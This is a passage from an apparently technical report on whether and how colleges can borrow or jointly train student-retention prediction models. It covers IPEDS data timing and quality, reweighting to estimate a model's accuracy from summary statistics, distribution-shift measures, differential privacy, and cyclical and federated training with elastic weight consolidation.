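|---|---|---|
| Fall 2024 collection, provisional | Institutional characteristics for 2024–25; completions and 12-month enrolment for 2023–24 | 23 September 2025 |
| Spring 2025 collection, provisional | Enrolment in autumn 2024, staff, finance and libraries | January 2026 |
| Fall 2025 collection, provisional | First release of the 2025–26 cycle | 28 July 2026 |

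The dates come from NCES (2025), NCES's *This Week In IPEDS (TWII)* (2026) and the agency's list of survey components. The January release also included final, revised data from the spring 2024 collection, first published in provisional form a year earlier. IPEDS still has 12 survey components, and the government has approved the collection until 31 August 2027, according to NCES's *Integrated Postsecondary Education Data System (IPEDS) 2025-26 through 2026-27* (2025).

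The quality of the data is less certain than their timing, and the Pell Institute reports that researchers have been cautious about it. NCES used to work with states and institutions on common standards and good reporting practice, but it ended or sharply reduced those partnerships in early 2025. Mulligan and Sharkey, in *NCES Collaborative Relationships That Improve Data Quality*, expect the cuts to affect the statistics over time. A decline in quality would be hard to notice in a similarity score, because a misreported figure for part-time students would only make two colleges look more or less alike than they are.

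Some weaknesses in the data predate the cuts. In a report by the research organisation Ithaka S+R, state agencies were generally confident in the data but described inconsistent reporting by institutions and little coverage of non-credit courses. Non-credit teaching is a large part of many community colleges' work, so two colleges may differ greatly in a way that IPEDS barely records. The agencies also complained that the data arrive too late for policy and budget decisions. The delay matters less for choosing a model, because a college's size and student mix usually change slowly.

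The newest component of IPEDS, on admissions, is open only to institutions that award bachelor's degrees or higher. NCES expected about 1,660 four-year institutions to complete it in 2025–26. Its data could refine comparisons between universities but would be missing for every two-year college.

The collection may change again. The Department of Education has asked for advice on redesigning NCES. In a reply dated 3 December 2026, PostsecData (2026), a coalition of organisations that use data on higher education, urged the department to keep collecting data on institutions and proposed a federal network of student-level data. Martinez and Provasnik (2026), in *A Vision and Strategy for Remaking the National Center for Education Statistics*, written for the American Statistical Association, argue that weaknesses in the agency's structure and resources had held it back for years. A group of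 colleges that wants to match models by public statistics should save a copy of the files it uses, so it can repeat the comparison if a variable disappears.

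## Estimating a model's accuracy from summary statistics of the records

The public statistics in Yao and colleagues' study describe each institution as a whole. A college can also compute averages from its own student records, such as the mean age of the students who left, and send them to the university. The university uses these averages to estimate how accurate its model would be at the college. No student's record leaves either institution, and the university doesn't have to release its model.

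Medical papers typically publish such averages in their first table, which lists the characteristics of patients with and without the outcome. *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics* (El-Hay and Yanover, 2022) proposes a method that needs only such a table from the target. The method weights the source's records so that their averages match the target's, then measures the model's accuracy on the weighted records.

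### How the reweighting works

Suppose the university's model predicts correctly for 80% of full-time students and 65% of part-time students. Part-time students make up 20% of the university, so the model's overall accuracy there is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.77. The college reports that 60% of its students are part-time. To match that figure, the university gives each part-time student in its records a weight of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 and each full-time student a weight of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The estimated accuracy at the college is the weighted accuracy, 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.71.

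The example uses the share of correct predictions because the overall figure is then an average of the two groups' figures. That is not true of the AUC, which also compares leavers in one group with stayers in the other. To estimate the AUC, the university counts each leaver-stayer pair in proportion to the product of the two students' weights:

AUC = Σ wᵢwⱼ · [pᵢ > pⱼ] / Σ wᵢwⱼ.

The sums run over every leaver i and every stayer j, and the bracket is 1 if the leaver has the higher predicted probability and 0 otherwise.

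With dozens of averages to match, nobody can work out the weights by hand. Let zᵢ be the list of facts about student i whose averages the college has reported, let μ be those averages, and let n be the number of students in the university's records. The university solves

minimise Σ wᵢ log(n wᵢ)

subject to Σ wᵢzᵢ = μ, Σ wᵢ = 1 and wᵢ ≥ 0.

The constraints make the weighted averages equal the college's. With thousands of students and a few dozen averages, infinitely many sets of weights do that, including some that put nearly all the weight on a handful of students. The quantity to minimise is zero when all the weights are equal and grows as they become more uneven, so the solution is the most even set of weights that reproduces the averages. El-Hay and Yanover prove that it has the form

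wᵢ = exp(ν · zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(ν · zₖ),

where ν contains one number for each reported average. The computer therefore searches for a few dozen numbers instead of thousands of weights. In the example ν is a single number, log 6 or about 1.79, because a part-time student counts six times as much as a full-time one. If no weights match the averages exactly, the researchers accept a small mismatch.

### Averages split by outcome

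The estimate of 0.71 relies on part-time students at the two institutions being alike. If many part-time students at the college leave because of jobs or family, which their academic records do not show, the model might be right about only 55% of the college's part-time students. Its true accuracy at the college would then be 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.65, but the university would still estimate 0.71 because the college would still report 60% part-time students.

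El-Hay and Yanover reduce this problem by using averages split by outcome. Suppose the college also reports that 40% of its students left, and that 70% of the leavers and 53% of the stayers were part-time. The university can then work out a weight for each of four groups: part-time leavers, full-time leavers, part-time stayers and full-time stayers.

| Group | Share at the university | Share at the college | Weight |
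|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, left | 6% | 12% | 2.0 |
| Part-time, left | 4% | 28% | 7.0 |
| Full-time, stayed | 74% | 28% | 0.4 |
| Part-time, stayed | 16% | 32% | 2.0 |

In the weighted records, 40% of all students and 47% of part-time students leave, the same rates as at the college. Weights based only on the share of part-time students would have produced an overall leaving rate of 15%. Splitting the averages by outcome therefore allows for a relationship between part-time study and leaving that differs between the university and the college. It does not allow for differences in characteristics that the averages leave out, such as grades. The part-time leavers in the weighted records are still the university's, each counted seven times, and their grades may differ greatly from those of the college's part-time leavers.

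For a model with thirty features, the college would send 61 numbers: thirty averages for leavers, thirty for stayers, and the share who left. It needs past outcomes to compute these, so if it can also get the model, it should test the model on its own students instead. The estimate is more useful when a vendor won't release its model before a sale, when the college wants to narrow down a long list of models, or when the college's averages are already published.

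A college with no past outcomes can report only summary statistics of its students' features. The university must then assume that students with the same features are equally likely to leave at both institutions. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (Sheng, Sun and Huang, 2026) shows that, in this situation, the exponential weights correctly estimate the average of an outcome in large samples if either the expected outcome or the logarithm of the true weights is a linear function of the reported features. This result would apply to the share of correct predictions, which is an average, but not directly to the AUC.

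Both conditions can fail when combinations of features matter. Suppose part-time students at the college are mostly over 25 and those at the university are mostly younger. Weights that match the average age and the share of part-time students separately may still produce too few older part-time students. The college could also report the share of students who are both part-time and over 25. Alternatively, Sheng and colleagues let the analyst choose another formula for the weights, as long as the number of unknowns is at most one more than the number of reported averages. The analyst has to guess a suitable formula, but the researchers provide a test of whether it fits.

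### Students the source does not have

Weighting can count a student seven times but cannot create one. The method therefore requires that every kind of student at the target also exists at the source:

P_source(z) > 0 whenever P_target(z) > 0.

This is the positivity condition. It applies in only one direction, so the university may have kinds of students that the college lacks. If the source's records leave out part of the target population, weighting cannot recover it and the estimate may stay biased. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) makes this point about the similar case of weighting outside data to resemble a model's training data.

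The university can detect some violations. If 5% of the college's students are over 50 and the university has none, no weights will reproduce that figure. But if the university has part-time students and students over 50, and none who are both, it may match both averages without noticing the gap.

El-Hay and Yanover also assume proximity, meaning that the target population resembles the source records under the most even weighting that reproduces the target's averages. Nobody can check this assumption from the averages alone, but it becomes more plausible as the target reports more detail.

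Very uneven weights are a warning sign because the estimate then depends on few people. One rough measure of the effective number of people is n · e^(−D), where D is the minimised quantity above. For the four groups in the table, D is 0.58, so 20,000 student records would count as about 11,000.

### Simulations and clinical tests

El-Hay and Yanover first tested the method on simulated data, where they could control how source and target differed. Each person had ten features, two of which directly affected the outcome, and a hidden characteristic that influenced the features and the outcome. The direct effects of the two features were both 1 in the source, but 0.2 and 0.8 in the target. The summary statistics from the target were the mean and variance of every feature, calculated separately for people with and without the outcome. They did not include correlations between features, and the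 researchers varied how much these correlations differed between source and target. The table shows averages over 200 simulated models, with 5,000 people in each dataset. The last column applies the rough measure above.

| Shift in correlations | AUC at source | AUC at target | Average error of estimate | People the estimate effectively rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.841 | 0.726 | 0.011 | 3,300 |
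| Medium | 0.850 | 0.735 | 0.019 | 1,300 |
| Strong | 0.847 | 0.733 | 0.043 | 90 |

Using the source's AUC as the estimate would have given an error of about 0.115 in every row. With a weak shift, the method removed about 90% of that error even though the relationship between features and outcome had changed, because the averages were split by outcome. With a strong shift, it removed about 60%. The extreme weights were a sign that the last row was less reliable.

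In a clinical test, the researchers used British primary-care records of patients with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, to predict surgery or death within three years. They trained the models on English patients over 34 and estimated the AUC for younger ones, of whom 7.3% had the outcome, compared with 16.1% of the older group. They then trained on patients up to 64 and estimated the AUC for older ones. The estimates were close to the actual AUCs, particularly for the younger patients, where the source's AUC was furthest off. When the researchers trained on patients in England and estimated the AUC for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, the estimates were also much closer to the actual AUCs than the source's AUC was.

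The researchers removed age from the features in the age experiments because no weighting of people over 34 could match the average age of the younger group. All the records came from one database, so the tests did not include the differences in recording practice that a real borrower would face.

For a harder test, they took three published scores that predict stroke in women with atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder. Another team had already published the scores' AUCs in several databases, along with patient averages. El-Hay and Yanover weighted British records to match those averages and estimated the AUCs without contacting anyone. For the ATRIA score, the confidence interval included the actual AUC in three of six databases. In two others, the estimate was closer to the actual AUC than the British AUC was. Part of the remaining error may come from a mismatch in how stroke was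 defined. The researchers counted deaths as strokes in the British records because general practices there often fail to record a stroke in patients who die. They could make no estimate for two further databases because the published averages were incomplete.

El-Hay, Reps and Yanover (2023) ran a larger test in *Estimating model performance on external data sources from their summary statistics*, using five American databases with between 206,000 and 3.3 million patients each. All the patients were taking medication for major depression. The models predicted the first occurrence of five conditions, such as a seizure or a fracture, within a year. They trained a small model on age and sex and a larger one that added 84 facts about medical history, and compared the estimated and actual AUCs for pairs of databases.

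For most of the larger models, the estimate was closer to the actual AUC at the target than the source's own AUC was. The estimates for the age and sex model were less reliable and sometimes further off than the source's AUC. For some of the source and target pairs with poor age and sex estimates, the software gave no estimate for the larger model because the populations appeared not to overlap. In one database, 97% of patients were 65 or over, and in another, under 1% were. A target that reports more features therefore also helps the source notice when it should not make an estimate.

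Estimates of the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), were very accurate for both models. El-Hay and colleagues left the reason for future research, but it is probably that the outcomes were rare. When 0.4% of patients have a seizure, the Brier score is close to 0.004 for almost any reasonable model, so weights that reproduce the number of seizures get it nearly right. An accurate estimate of the Brier score would therefore not help a hospital judge how well the model ranks its patients.

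The researchers computed confidence intervals by resampling the source's records, which leaves out the uncertainty in the target's averages. If a college has 50 leavers, a share computed among them has a standard error of up to seven percentage points. Sheng and colleagues' variance formula includes this uncertainty, at least for averages. El-Hay and colleagues still expect that somebody will eventually have to test the model on the target's records, and they see the estimates as a way to rule out poor models early.

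### Predicting the loss from a measure of difference

A hospital could also measure how much its patients differ from the source's and use the difference to estimate how far the model's AUC would fall. This estimate would be useful for models that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. According to *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of models for intensive care, AUCs often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 on outside data, and only a third of the studies had tested their models on such data.

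*Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes a model trained on 153,821 hospital stays at one health system and applied unchanged at five others. The model used gradient-boosted trees to predict moderate or severe acute kidney injury within 48 hours. Its AUC was 0.81 at the source and between 0.68 and 0.80 at the other sites.

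The researchers compared the sites one variable at a time, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD = (average similarity within the source) + (average similarity within the target) − 2 × (average similarity between source and target).

The similarity of two patients is highest when their values are equal and falls towards zero as the values move apart. If both sites have the same distribution, the three terms cancel out. Song and colleagues combined the results using each variable's importance in the model, and added a penalty for variables that the target lacks. They called the total adjMMD and fitted a straight line to the losses:

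loss of AUC = −0.018 + 0.344 × adjMMD.

With the model's 13 most important variables, the correlation between adjMMD and the loss was 0.95. An adjMMD of 0.2 would mean an expected loss of about 0.05.

Song and colleagues present adjMMD as a way to predict performance without full disclosure of the target's data, since the target would disclose only 13 variables instead of thousands. The method still needs much more than averages. Its formula compares every source patient's value with every target patient's value, so one party must hold both lists. In the study, all six sites supplied de-identified records. Because the formula takes each variable separately, the target could probably send 13 histograms that don't link values from the same patient, though Song and colleagues did not test this.

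The correlation of 0.95 probably overstates how well the line would predict the loss at a new hospital. The researchers fitted it to the five health systems where they already knew the loss, and chose 13 variables because that number gave the highest correlation. When they repeated the analysis with each site as the source and with two other types of model, the correlation exceeded 0.9 for 16 of the 18 models, but the slope varied. Their combined estimate of the slope was 0.257, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.44. At an adjMMD of 0.3, that range corresponds to a loss of 0.01 to 0.12.

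adjMMD is also calculated without outcome data, so it cannot detect differences like the one Song and colleagues found, where higher haemoglobin went with a higher risk of kidney injury at one site and a lower risk at another. A hospital could use the line only if somebody had already tested the model at several similar sites, which a vendor with many customers could do but a single university could not.

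Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, found a much weaker relationship among 12 American intensive-care units. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,500 patients to predict death and tested it at the other 11. The distance between two hospitals in age, sex, race and death rates did not correlate significantly with the loss of AUC. They also trained a classifier to tell the two hospitals' patients apart, and its average score did correlate with the change in AUC, at −0.30. This correlation accounts for about 9% of the variation, and training the classifier requires both hospitals' records.

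This result is consistent with El-Hay and Yanover's. A distance between averages counts a difference in sex equally whether or not the model uses sex. Reweighting runs the model again on the weighted records, so a difference changes the estimate only if it affects the model's predictions or the people the model has to rank.

### When extra records make a model worse

Before institutions agree to train a model together, each has to decide whether outside records would improve its predictions. More data reduces random error, but data from a different population introduces systematic error. Suppose the college has records of only 100 past students and wants to estimate its leaving rate, which is actually 40%. Using only its own records, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points. Adding 900 students from a neighbouring college with a rate of 44% reduces the typical error to 3.9 points. If it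 instead adds 900 students from the university, where 10% leave, the combined rate will be around 13%, a far worse estimate than its own 100 records would give.

Shen and colleagues measured the effect on real models by adding a second hospital's records to the first hospital's training data. The change in AUC ranged from a gain of 0.08 at one hospital to a loss of 0.01 at another. When they added three hospitals at once, the AUC in one case rose from 0.842 to 0.855 with the three most similar hospitals by the classifier's score, and fell to 0.826 with the three least similar. These differences are small compared with the standard error of about 0.046 for a single test set of 400 patients with about 30 deaths, though Shen and colleagues averaged over repeated splits.

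Adding the three most similar hospitals had an inconsistent effect on accuracy for the worst-served group, raising it from 0.583 to 0.833 at one hospital and lowering it from 0.750 to 0.500 at another. The researchers think small samples are the likely cause.

*When More is Less* (2023) identifies one way that extra data does harm. Chest X-rays contain traces of the hospital that took them, and neural networks could distinguish some sources almost perfectly from the central eight by eight pixels of an image. If a disease is rare at the added hospital, a model can learn to treat signs of that hospital as evidence that a patient is healthy. For most diseases, the rarer the disease was in the added data, the more the added data hurt the worst-served group. Balancing the data often helped but sometimes made things worse.

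The same could happen if the college and the university pooled their records. Any feature that identifies the university, such as a type of course offered only there, would become a sign that a student will stay.

### Predicting whether protected data will help

Kovačević and colleagues derived a formula that predicts, before anybody combines the records, how much outside data will help or hurt under differential privacy. They study linear regression, in which the outcome at institution c is a weighted sum of features plus random variation. Institution 1 is the target. Write b for the coefficients at the target and h_c for the difference between those and the coefficients at institution c. The method estimates all of them together:

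minimise (1/n) [ ‖y₁ − X₁b‖² + Σ w_c ‖y_c − X_c(b + h_c)‖² ] + λ‖b‖² + Σ λ_c‖h_c‖².

X holds the features and y the outcomes, and every institution except the target adds noise to its outcomes first. A very large λ_c forces h_c to zero, which pools institution c's records with the target's. If λ_c is zero, institution c has no influence on b. Under a further assumption that the coefficients follow normal distributions, the researchers find the best weight:

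w_c = (random variation at the target) / (random variation at c + privacy noise at c),

with all three expressed as variances. If the random variation is 1 at both institutions and the privacy noise is 4, each outside record counts one-fifth as much as one of the target's own.

The formula for the expected error uses the number of records at each institution, the size of the noise, the variances and correlations of the features, and how far the coefficients differ. It assumes that:

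- the outcome is a continuous number, such as a grade, and depends linearly on the features;
- each institution has more records than features, and both numbers are large;
- no feature is nearly a copy of a combination of others;
- the outcomes stay within the limits that the privacy method imposes, so it doesn't have to cut any off.

If institutions also add noise to the features, the theory requires those features to be normally distributed. The theory does not cover yes-or-no outcomes or the AUC, so a college could not apply the formula directly to a retention model.

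The researchers compared the formula's predictions with measured errors on three datasets: Portuguese students' grades at two schools, first-year grades at American law schools in six tiers, and house prices in districts of Beijing. The target had 100 training records in each test. The predictions followed the changes in error as the researchers added outside records and noise. They then used the formula to choose which law-school tier to add first. The table shows how much the error fell, as a percentage of the error with the target's own data.

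| Variance of the privacy noise | Formula's choice | Random choice | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| 16 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.9% |

The formula's gains were small. It was clearly better than chance without noise, but this advantage disappeared as the noise grew. The noise also protects privacy less than one might expect from its variance. If the grades, which have a variance of 1, stay within two standard deviations of the mean, a noise variance of 4 corresponds to an ε of about 12 and a variance of 16 to about 5 (with δ = 0.00001). The noise protects only the grades, because none is added to the features.

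Kovačević and colleagues describe the formula's inputs as population-level quantities that could come from public statistics. But in their test of choosing a source, they estimated these inputs from a separate half of each dataset, without privacy noise. For thirty features, an institution would have to supply 465 variances and covariances, 30 coefficients and the size of the random variation. Public datasets such as IPEDS do not contain these. The coefficients are themselves a trained linear model, so an institution that published them would already have given the college a model to borrow. The formula therefore makes most sense where an earlier study or a public sample has already provided the figures.

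On average, no choice of source in these tests made predictions worse, even when the researchers picked at random. They chose the weights and penalties by checking results on about a fifth of the target's records, so they could give an unhelpful source little influence. For the law schools, that fifth was probably several hundred students, far more than the 100 in the training data. A college with only 100 records in total would have a much less reliable check.

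## Training one model at several institutions in turn

Colleges that expect to benefit from training on one another's records but cannot pool them can use sequential training, in which each college trains the model on its own records and then passes it to the next. How well this works depends on how often the model is passed on, the order of the colleges and how much they differ.

### A single pass, a cycle and an average

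In a single pass, also called single weight transfer, each institution trains the model once, usually until it stops improving, and then sends the weights on. In cyclical weight transfer, each institution trains the model for a fixed number of epochs (passes through its own records) per visit, and the model returns many times.

Federated averaging is the standard form of federated learning. In each round, the coordinator averages the institutions' updated weights in proportion to each institution's number of records,

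w = (n₁/n) w₁ + (n₂/n) w₂ + … + (n_K/n) w_K,

and sends the result back for another round. Here w_k stands for the weights from institution k, n_k for its number of records and n for the total. If a university with 20,000 students arrives at 1.0 for some weight and a college with 4,000 arrives at 0.4, the average is 0.9. *Federated Deep Learning for Privacy-Preserving Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction* (2026) describes a network of this kind between two cohort studies, Lifelines and the Rotterdam Study, in which a separate aggregator computes the average.

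| | Single pass | Cyclical weight transfer | Federated averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an institution sends | Its updated weights, once | Its updated weights, once per cycle | Its updated weights, once per round |
| Who receives them | The next institution | The next institution | The coordinator |
| Files sent with 5 institutions and 30 cycles or rounds | 4 | About 150 | 300 |
| Who is working | One institution at a time | One institution at a time | All at once |

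A logistic regression with 31 numbers fits in a tiny file, so staff time matters more than bandwidth. If each college needs a day to train, a cycle through five colleges takes five days, while a federated round takes one. The federated group also has to agree on a coordinator, who sees every institution's weights. A single pass requires one work session and one file from each college, which is about as much as many colleges could manage.

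### Four simulated hospitals

Chang and colleagues introduced cyclical weight transfer and compared it with the alternatives on three collections of images: the eye photographs and everyday photographs described earlier, and mammograms on which the model had to tell benign masses from malignant ones. Each of the four simulated hospitals had 1,500 eye patients, half of them healthy, but only about 260 mammograms. The table gives percentage accuracy on new images.

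| Training method | Eye photographs | Mammograms | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital's records (average of four) | 56.3 | 55.7 | 32.0 |
| Averaged predictions of the four models | 60.0 | 61.1 | 38.6 |
| Single pass | 68.1 | 61.1 | 37.9 |
| Cyclical, moving every 5 to 20 epochs | 76.1 | 67.2 | 47.1 |
| Cyclical, moving every 1 to 4 epochs | 77.5 | 69.2 | 48.3 |
| Pooled records | 78.7 | 70.7 | 48.9 |

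Cyclical training came within about one or two points of training on pooled records in all three collections. Averaging the predictions, as voting transfer does, helped much less, because averaging four models that are barely better than chance does not produce a good one. A model that returns to each hospital repeatedly can learn patterns too faint to find in any single hospital's data. In a further test, the researchers split the 6,000 eye patients among 20 hospitals. A model trained on one hospital's 300 patients had an accuracy of 49.8%, no better than guessing. With all 20 hospitals in the cycle, accuracy reached 78.7%, the same as with pooled records.

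Moving the model between institutions more often improved accuracy by one or two percentage points. For the eye photographs, the difference was statistically significant across repeated runs (p < 0.001), but all runs used the same 3,000 test patients, so the p-value reflects randomness in training and not in the choice of test patients. The mammogram results are even less certain, because with 229 test images, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of three percentage points.

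The random split made the test easier than real life. All the hospitals in an experiment had similar numbers of patients, and their images came from a single collection, so they differed only by chance. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues note that Chang's team also tried lower resolution and unbalanced classes, but do not consider this a substitute for the differences between real hospitals. Even so, the single pass lost ten points on the eye photographs. Differences between populations cannot explain that loss, so the model probably adapted too closely to the last 1,500 patients it trained on.

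The researchers also used a shared validation set of 3,000 patients to decide when to slow down training. Real hospitals would not have such a set unless they pooled some records.

### Real hospitals, with and without privacy noise

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues ran cyclical training on the intensive-care records of real hospitals, both without noise and with the differential privacy method described earlier. The table shows the AUC for predicting death and the difference between cyclical training and training on pooled records, with a minus sign where cyclical training did worse.

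| Hospitals | Cyclical | Compared with pooled | Cyclical with noise | Compared with pooled, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.738 | −0.005 | 0.662 | −0.021 |
| 2 | 0.762 | +0.002 | 0.706 | −0.014 |
| 3 | 0.789 | −0.005 | 0.753 | −0.027 |
| 4 | 0.797 | −0.007 | 0.780 | −0.005 |
| 5 | 0.801 | −0.007 | 0.792 | +0.003 |

With only one hospital there is no cycling, so the two methods should give the same result. The differences in the first row, 0.005 without noise and 0.021 with it, therefore show roughly how much the AUC varies between runs. Most of the other differences are about that size, so moving the model between hospitals lowered the AUC little, if at all, even though the hospitals were real.

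The noise reduced performance much more, at least for a small group. As with pooled records, a hospital needed at least two partners before joining gave better results than training alone without noise.

Cyclical training also gave a weaker privacy guarantee than pooling. The highest ε was 3.84, at a hospital with 4,328 patients, compared with 2.88 for the pooled records. With batches of 100 patients, a given patient had a 2.3% chance of being in each batch at that hospital, but only a 0.4% chance in the pooled data. Records that are used more often need more noise for the same protection, so small hospitals need more noise when each hospital's privacy loss is calculated separately.

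### Why a model forgets

When a model trained at one institution continues training at a second, it adjusts only to the second institution's records, and nothing in ordinary training preserves what it learned at the first. Severe loss of this earlier learning is usually called catastrophic forgetting.

The length of each visit matters, as an invented example shows. Suppose the best weight on failed courses is 1.0 for the university's records, 0.4 for the college's, and 0.7 for both together. In a single pass with thorough training, the university brings the weight to 1.0. If the college's training then moves it 90% of the way to 0.4, the weight ends at 0.46, and the university's records have almost no influence on the final model.

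Cycling with equally thorough visits does not help, because the weight swings between 0.95 after each visit to the university and 0.45 after each visit to the college. But if each visit moves the weight only 10% of the way toward that institution's best value, it settles between 0.72 after the university and 0.68 after the college. Short visits keep the weight close to a value that suits both, which is probably why Chang and colleagues got better results when the model moved more often.

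The example also shows why a cyclical model keeps changing and why the stopping point matters. Nobody can tell from the college's records alone that 0.45 is a worse compromise than 0.68. When training adds privacy noise, a hospital that uses up its allowed ε drops out, and the model may gradually forget that hospital's patients while training continues elsewhere.

*A comparative study of federated learning methods for COVID-19 detection* describes differences between sites as a notable challenge for cyclical weight transfer, which has no way to handle them. Researchers have proposed several remedies, and the one tried on retention models is elastic weight consolidation.

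### Elastic weight consolidation

This method, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes it costly to change the weights that mattered most at the earlier institution. The college minimises

L_college(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

L_college is the ordinary training error on the college's records, θᵢ is weight number i, and θᵢ* is its value when the model arrived from the university. Fᵢ is the importance of that weight at the university, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training, while a very large λ would leave the model almost unchanged at the college.

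The university calculates Fᵢ from its own records. During training, each student contributes a correction to each weight, and Fᵢ is the average of the squares of those corrections once the model is finished. In a logistic regression, that is

Fᵢ = average of xᵢ² (y − p)²,

where xᵢ is the student's value for the feature, p is the predicted probability of leaving, and y is 1 if the student left and 0 otherwise. A feature that is zero for most students gets a low importance, because the university's records contain little information about it.

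Suppose the university sends a model with two weights, one for failed courses and one for part-time study. Few of its students are part-time, so the part-time weight has low importance. Suppose the college's training error is bowl-shaped, with a steepness of 0.16 for both weights, and λ is 4. Each weight then ends at an average of the two institutions' values, weighted 0.16 for the college and λFᵢ for the university.

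| Weight | University's value | Importance F | College's own best value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed courses | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Part-time study | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

For failed courses, the calculation is (0.16 × 0.4 + 0.32 × 1.0) / 0.48 = 0.8. The model keeps most of what it learned about failed courses from the university's many records, and learns about part-time study mostly from the college.

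The college cannot calculate the importance values without the university's records, so the university has to send the values with the weights. For a model with 31 weights, the file then contains 62 numbers. A third institution would need importance values that cover both earlier institutions.

These extra numbers can also reveal whether a particular student left. Suppose only one of the university's 20,000 students is in a certain programme, and the model has a separate weight for that programme. Multiplying that weight's importance by 20,000 gives (y − p)² for that student. If the model predicts a 0.1 probability of leaving for someone with that student's profile, the result is 0.81 if the student left and 0.01 if not. Merging small categories prevents this. The university could also replace (y − p)² with p(1 − p), which depends on the model's probabilities, not the actual outcomes.

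### A second college to narrow the AUC gap

Yao and colleagues used a single pass with elastic weight consolidation to make retention models fairer. Choosing the most similar source had not narrowed the AUC gap, and they reasoned that more diverse training data might. For each of their 23 community colleges, they took the model from the institution most similar to the college on public statistics and trained it further at a second institution. For the second, they considered only institutions with an overall similarity to the college above 0.6 and chose the one whose student demographics differed most from the college's.

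The abstract describes choosing training institutions by demographic similarity. A college that followed this literally would choose the institution with the most similar students as its second, which is the opposite of what the researchers did. The 0.6 threshold probably did little more than exclude the research universities, since the similarity scores fell into two clusters with none between 0.45 and 0.65.

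Eleven of the 23 colleges had an AUC gap above 0.10 with the first model. After the extra training, the gap narrowed at eight of the eleven, though AUC fell at some of those eight. Across all 23 colleges, the distribution of gaps changed notably by the researchers' 5% threshold, but the distribution of AUCs did not.

This is weak evidence that the method works. If the extra training moved gaps up or down at random, eight or more of eleven would narrow about 11% of the time. Random movement would probably favour narrowing, because the researchers selected colleges whose gaps were large with the first model. Some of those gaps were presumably large by chance and would tend to move back towards the average after retraining. The researchers found that larger starting gaps changed more and concluded that sequential training helps the least fair models most, but chance would produce the same pattern.

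The reported sizes of the change are hard to interpret. The Wasserstein distances between the gaps before and after were 0.26 for all colleges, 0.37 for those with starting gaps above 0.05, and 0.46 for those above 0.10. If these were in units of AUC, the typical gap in the last group would have changed by almost 0.5, the full difference between guessing and perfect ranking. The researchers must have rescaled the gaps or calculated the distance in some other way, but the paper doesn't specify which. The figures therefore can't be read as reductions in the AUC gap.

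The study also did not isolate the effect of demographics. A comparison with a second college chosen at random would have shown whether different students made the model fairer or whether any extra training would have done so. The paper gives no value for λ, so it is unclear how much of the first institution's model was retained.

Finally, the researchers held all the records themselves and trained the models as if each college's data were out of reach of the others, so no weights were sent between colleges. Chang and colleagues did the same. This is a reasonable way to measure accuracy, but it does not test whether 23 colleges could run compatible software, prepare their data in the same way and do their part on time.

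### The order of the visits

When a model is trained at each institution only once, the last institution has the most influence on it, so the order matters. Lee, Dobbins and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Transferability of Neural Network Clinical De-identification Systems*, with a model that finds names, dates and other identifying details in medical notes so that a hospital can remove them. They used three sets of notes from one hospital group: discharge summaries, a mixture of note types, and psychiatric intake notes. They trained the model on two sets in turn and tested it on the third. The scores are F1, in per cent.

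| Tested on | Better of the two sources alone | Best order | Reverse order | Both sources pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 75.2 (mixed) | 78.8 (psychiatric, then mixed) | 75.2 | 79.5 |
| Mixed notes | 73.5 (psychiatric) | 78.8 (discharge, then psychiatric) | 73.5 | 78.6 |
| Psychiatric notes | 82.3 (mixed) | 83.9 (discharge, then mixed) | 82.3 | 81.7 |

In the best order, the second source added 1.6 to 5.3 points, and the result was about as good as pooling. In the reverse order, further training only made the model worse, so the scores in that column are identical to those of the first source alone.

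In all three cases, the best order ended with the source that worked better by itself. Lee and colleagues suspect that similarity to the target is involved, but they did not define or measure it. They also found the best order by testing on labelled notes from the target. A college without past outcomes couldn't do this and would have to guess the best order from public statistics.

Yao and colleagues used the opposite order, training at the most similar college first and the most demographically different one last. Elastic weight consolidation should limit how much the model forgets from earlier colleges, but the results of Lee and colleagues suggest trying the most similar college last. Yao and colleagues did not report a comparison of the two orders.

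In cyclical training, the group can change the order of institutions in each cycle. Souza, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *A multi-center distributed learning approach for Parkinson's disease classification*, tested this on 1,817 brain scans from 83 real centres, although they ran all the training on one computer. A new random order in each cycle consistently beat a fixed one. With one or two epochs per visit, the randomly ordered model matched the pooled model after about 24 cycles. With five epochs per visit, both the randomly ordered and fixed-order models did worse than the pooled model. This fits the example of the university and the college, where long visits caused large swings.

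The best cyclical model had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.81 for the model trained on pooled records. With 407 test scans, each figure has a standard error of about 0.02, so the difference could be due to chance. Both models may do worse at a new hospital. At least 50 of the 83 centres supplied scans only of healthy people or only of patients, and the test scans came from the same centres as the training scans, so a model could often predict the diagnosis just by identifying the centre's scanner. Many centres also supplied very few scans. *HarmonyTM*, which built on the same network, reports that 21 had fewer than five for training.

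### Sequential or federated: the theory

In the example of the weight on failed courses, federated averaging would settle at exactly 0.7 if the two institutions had the same number of records, however far each visit moved the weight. The university would pull it up and the college would pull it down by the same amount. Mathematical results are mixed, however, on whether averaging always beats taking turns.

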